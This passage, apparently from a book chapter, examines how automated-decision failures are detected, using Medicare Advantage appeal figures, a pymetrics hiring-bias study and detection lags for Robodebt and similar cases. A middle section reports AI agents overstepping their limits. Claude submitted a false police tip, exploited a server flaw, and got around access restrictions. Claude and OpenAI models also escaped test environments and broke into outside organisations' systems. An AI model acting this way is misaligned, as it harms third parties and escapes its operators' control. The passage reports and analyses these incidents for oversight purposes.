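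The latest figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%).

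The figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff, so they are evidence of how often people challenge denials in general.

The appealed denials are not a random sample, so their reversal rate of about 80% does not show that 80% of all the denials, or 3.3 million, were wrong. Doctors are more likely to take the time to appeal when the patient's case is strong. A reversal also may not mean that the first decision was a mistake, because KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. And an insurer may uphold a denial that was wrong.

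Even if every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, the error rate would still depend almost entirely on the cases nobody appealed.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Error rate for all denials | Contest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 51% |
| 40% | 45% | 21% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 98% | 9% |

The published figures are consistent with every row, so the contest rate could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

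The government's own Medicare coverage provides some evidence that people who seldom appeal denials do so only when they have a strong case. In 2022, suppliers and patients appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. But Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%) of the private insurers compared, so other differences matter too.

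Patients leave nearly nine in ten denials unchallenged, even though they have more reason to object than a customer who has lost $40 and often have a doctor to help them. Some of those denials were surely correct, but customers are unlikely to contest small refusals more often. Patients who win can also suffer from the delay.

On 1 January 2026, the US government began testing AI and other technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The WISeR pilot runs in six states and covers selected services, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and electrical nerve stimulators. Medicare's published appeal figures changed after 2022, so KFF could not extend its comparison beyond that year. Outsiders therefore have no recent baseline for judging whether the pilot leads to more appeals.

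### Job rejections that no applicant could see through

An applicant rejected by software cannot tell whether it rejects people like her unusually often, because finding out requires data on many applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

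Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, the employer picks at least 50 of its current employees, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. It did not recommend about 42% of applications.

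Formally, this is level 2 on the scale of decision authority, because the employer makes the final decision. But each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for staff to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

American regulators use a rule of thumb to decide which hiring processes deserve scrutiny. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if chance is unlikely to explain it. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found no problem.

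Pooling can hide a large gap at a few employers. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of ten jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine jobs | 60 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The tenth job | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
| All ten jobs together | 600 of 1,000 | 549 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

The tenth job fails the test badly, but the pooled figures pass. When the researchers tested real positions one at a time, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to positions that failed the test for their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group for each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people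 and 29,300 more from Asian people would have got through.

A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination. The study also did not examine whether the games predict how well people do the job. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the study probably missed some positions with large gaps.

A right of appeal would have done little to reveal these gaps. A reviewer who checked one applicant's file would have found that she had played the games and that the model had calculated her score as designed. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare her with other applicants for the same job.

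Bommasani and colleagues also found that the same people kept getting rejected. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and among those who applied for ten, 4% were not recommended for any. If every application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. Part of the reason may be that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant at several employers.

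Some clustering would occur without a shared supplier, because some people are stronger applicants than others. The researchers therefore compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes much of the ordinary reason for the same person to be rejected repeatedly. So the comparison can't show how much of the clustering came from using a single supplier.

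In a simulation, researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing from a realistic range of jobs would have to apply for about 25 to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

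An AI agent's mistake may affect people who have no connection to its operator. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

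The tip went to a spam folder, which prevented any harm but also meant that nobody at the police department noticed it. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October. The police called the delay in notifying them "unacceptable".

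No person approved the submission, so the agent could act on outsiders without a check. The effect here was slight, but it could have been much worse if the tip had named an innocent person and got past the filter. That person might never have learned why detectives were asking about him, so he could not have challenged the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on websites run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's judgement.

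Anthropic had also been slow to find some more serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems.

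The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

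That result is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search, and Claude may overlook the same things when reading a transcript that it got wrong the first time. The January incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and complete logs shorten such delays only if somebody has a reason to search them.

### How long the failures took to surface

Detection lag is the time between the first wrong decisions and their public acknowledgement. The table counts an official or published finding as an acknowledgement, even if the operator disputes it.

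| Failure | First known cases | Public finding | Lag | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's false police tip | July 2026 | October 2026 | 12 weeks | The operator |
| Claude's earliest known break-in | January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 months | The operator's logs, on a second search |
| Michigan's false fraud findings | October 2013 | February 2016 | 2 years 4 months | State auditors, after claimants had sued |
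| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | The government's own legal advice, after years of criticism |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 or earlier | 2019 | At least 6 years | An official advisory committee |
| Uber's automatic suspensions | 2018 | August 2026 | About 8 years | A regulator, after drivers complained |
| Gaps in pymetrics's recommendations | December 2018 at the earliest | May 2026 | Up to 7 years 5 months | University researchers |

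The lags are only roughly comparable, because Michigan's starts when the software began deciding fraud cases, while Uber's starts with the earliest incidents the Dutch regulator examined. A court had also ruled against Uber in 2023 over permanent closures.

In most of the slow cases, somebody noticed the problem years before the authorities acknowledged it. Dutch officials warned of problems in 2013, Robodebt faced heavy criticism within about four months of becoming fully automated, and French drivers complained about Uber in 2020. Most of the delay came afterwards, while people who knew about the errors tried to get someone with authority to act. The hiring gaps were different because applicants had no way to notice them.

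Anthropic's two incidents were noticed fastest. The company gained nothing from either mistake, and it markets itself partly on safety, so it had a reason to look for them. The Australian and Dutch benefit agencies had savings targets, so they had less reason to look. Two incidents at one company aren't enough to show that operators with nothing to gain from errors find them sooner, but the difference fits the cost model.

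Journalists and unions also exposed some of the systems. The Verge published the letter about Amazon's Baltimore warehouse in April 2019, about 20 months after the earliest dismissals the letter covered. The letter revealed how the system worked but not how many dismissals were wrong. The Norwegian ruling on call-centre monitoring followed a union's complaint.

Failures become public much faster when outsiders can see them. Anyone who read the screenshots from the eating disorder charity's chatbot could tell that its dieting tips were dangerous to its users, but a stranger would have needed a claimant's old payslips to recognise one of Robodebt's false debts.

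The table includes only failures that were eventually detected, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. For example, nobody has reported checking whether Luna wrongly rejected any applicants at Andon Market, so the lag for any such error is still growing.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers and governments record AI failures in databases, including one run by the OECD that draws largely on news reports. Its entry on Claude's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes three affected organisations and events between April and July. The entry is dated 1 September, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the January incident.

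Such an entry exists because people looked for the problem and then reported it. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's disclosure led to news reports. Much of the change in July came from Anthropic looking harder, which someone plotting these entries by date might mistake for Claude suddenly becoming more dangerous.

The two companies from the start of this section show how contest rates distort such a database. Both have wronged 500 people, but the first receives 10 complaints a month and the second receives 200. If each complaint has a 1% chance of becoming a news story, the first company has about a 10% chance of appearing in the news in a given month, and the second has about an 87% chance.

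An entry is also a poor measure of a problem's size. The false police tip was a single form that nobody read, and it made national news because the operator was a leading AI company and the subject was murder. A retailer's software could wrongly refuse thousands of refunds without any news coverage. Old rule-based programs are also easier to miss because people may not think of them as AI, although the AI Incident Database includes Michigan's.

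If complaints from the people least able to object rarely reach the news, a count of incidents will make decisions about them look safer than they are, and the claim under test will look weaker. But Robodebt and the Dutch affair led to official inquiries with powers to obtain documents, so these failures are now far better documented than most mistakes that affect richer people. Very large failures tend to surface eventually, whoever they affect, while small and scattered ones may not.

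On this evidence, failures in 2027 and 2028 will probably accumulate first in wrongly refused refunds, blocked accounts and rejected job applications. The public will probably hear first about coding agents that damage a live product, chatbots that give shocking answers, and AI companies' own test incidents, because users can see these failures directly and the companies keep detailed logs. The first prediction would be wrong if large retailers and employers published audits before then that found few wrong refusals.

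### Finding the failures that nobody reports

A random audit can find errors that nobody has complained about. An auditor picks decisions at random, gathers the evidence again and works out how many were wrong. If 5% of the 10,000 monthly decisions were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors, and the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. At $4 per review, the audit would cost $1,600, compared with $40,000 to review every decision. A more careful audit at $40 per case would cost $16,000, which is still less than a quick review of every decision.

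The audit would find the same error rate whether people contested 2% or 40% of the mistakes. It would also make appeal figures far more useful, because together they would show roughly what share of mistakes people contest. If auditors examined 1,000 unappealed Medicare Advantage denials and found 400 wrong, the figures in the earlier table would imply that people contested about 21% of wrong denials.

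Auditors need evidence that the software didn't have. An audit of Robodebt that checked only the division would have approved almost every debt, while one that obtained payslips would have found the fault quickly. Random samples also tend to miss rare events. A sample of 400 from Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the three incidents. To find failures like these, an operator has to search all its records for specific warning signs.

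Hiring audits should test each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance describes audits that use data a supplier has pooled from several employers. Such an audit could pass the software in the ten-job example. A single position, however, may have too few applicants for a reliable test. If a small firm's software recommends six of ten White applicants and four of ten Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Auditors would have to combine several years of the firm's data before they could conclude much.

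Operators can easily publish appeal and reversal rates, since they usually have the figures already. Readers also need the number of decisions. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, about three times Elevance's 4.2%. But Elevance plans received three requests per member and UnitedHealth plans received one, so each insurer issued about 13 denials per 100 members. The government does not collect the figures by type of service, but KFF reports that a pilot is gathering more detail this year and may expand to all plans in 2027.

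Publishing rates of successful appeals can also give operators an incentive to make appeals harder, so that fewer people win them and the operator looks more accurate. For the same reason, operators might settle strong complaints informally before they count as appeals. Regulators could guard against both by auditing a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

Telling people that software has made a decision about them, why, and how to challenge it should lead them to contest more of the wrong decisions. If a regulator investigates after 20 complaints, raising the share of wrong decisions that people contest from 2% to 10% cuts the number made before an investigation from 1,000 to 200. Notice can therefore speed up detection even when it does not prevent the first errors. Outsiders also need notice, as the Philadelphia police could have checked their records in July if Anthropic had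 known about the tip and told them.

People will notice some failures, including the gaps in hiring, only if independent researchers can study the data. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics restricted what they could reveal about the company and ended their access in December 2025, though it did not let the company edit or veto their findings. Voluntary access is also likely to make an industry look better than it is, because companies that expect bad results have less reason to grant it. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, but its software still failed the test for some positions. Suppliers that make less effort may have larger gaps, but researchers can't find out unless those companies agree to share their data or the law requires it.
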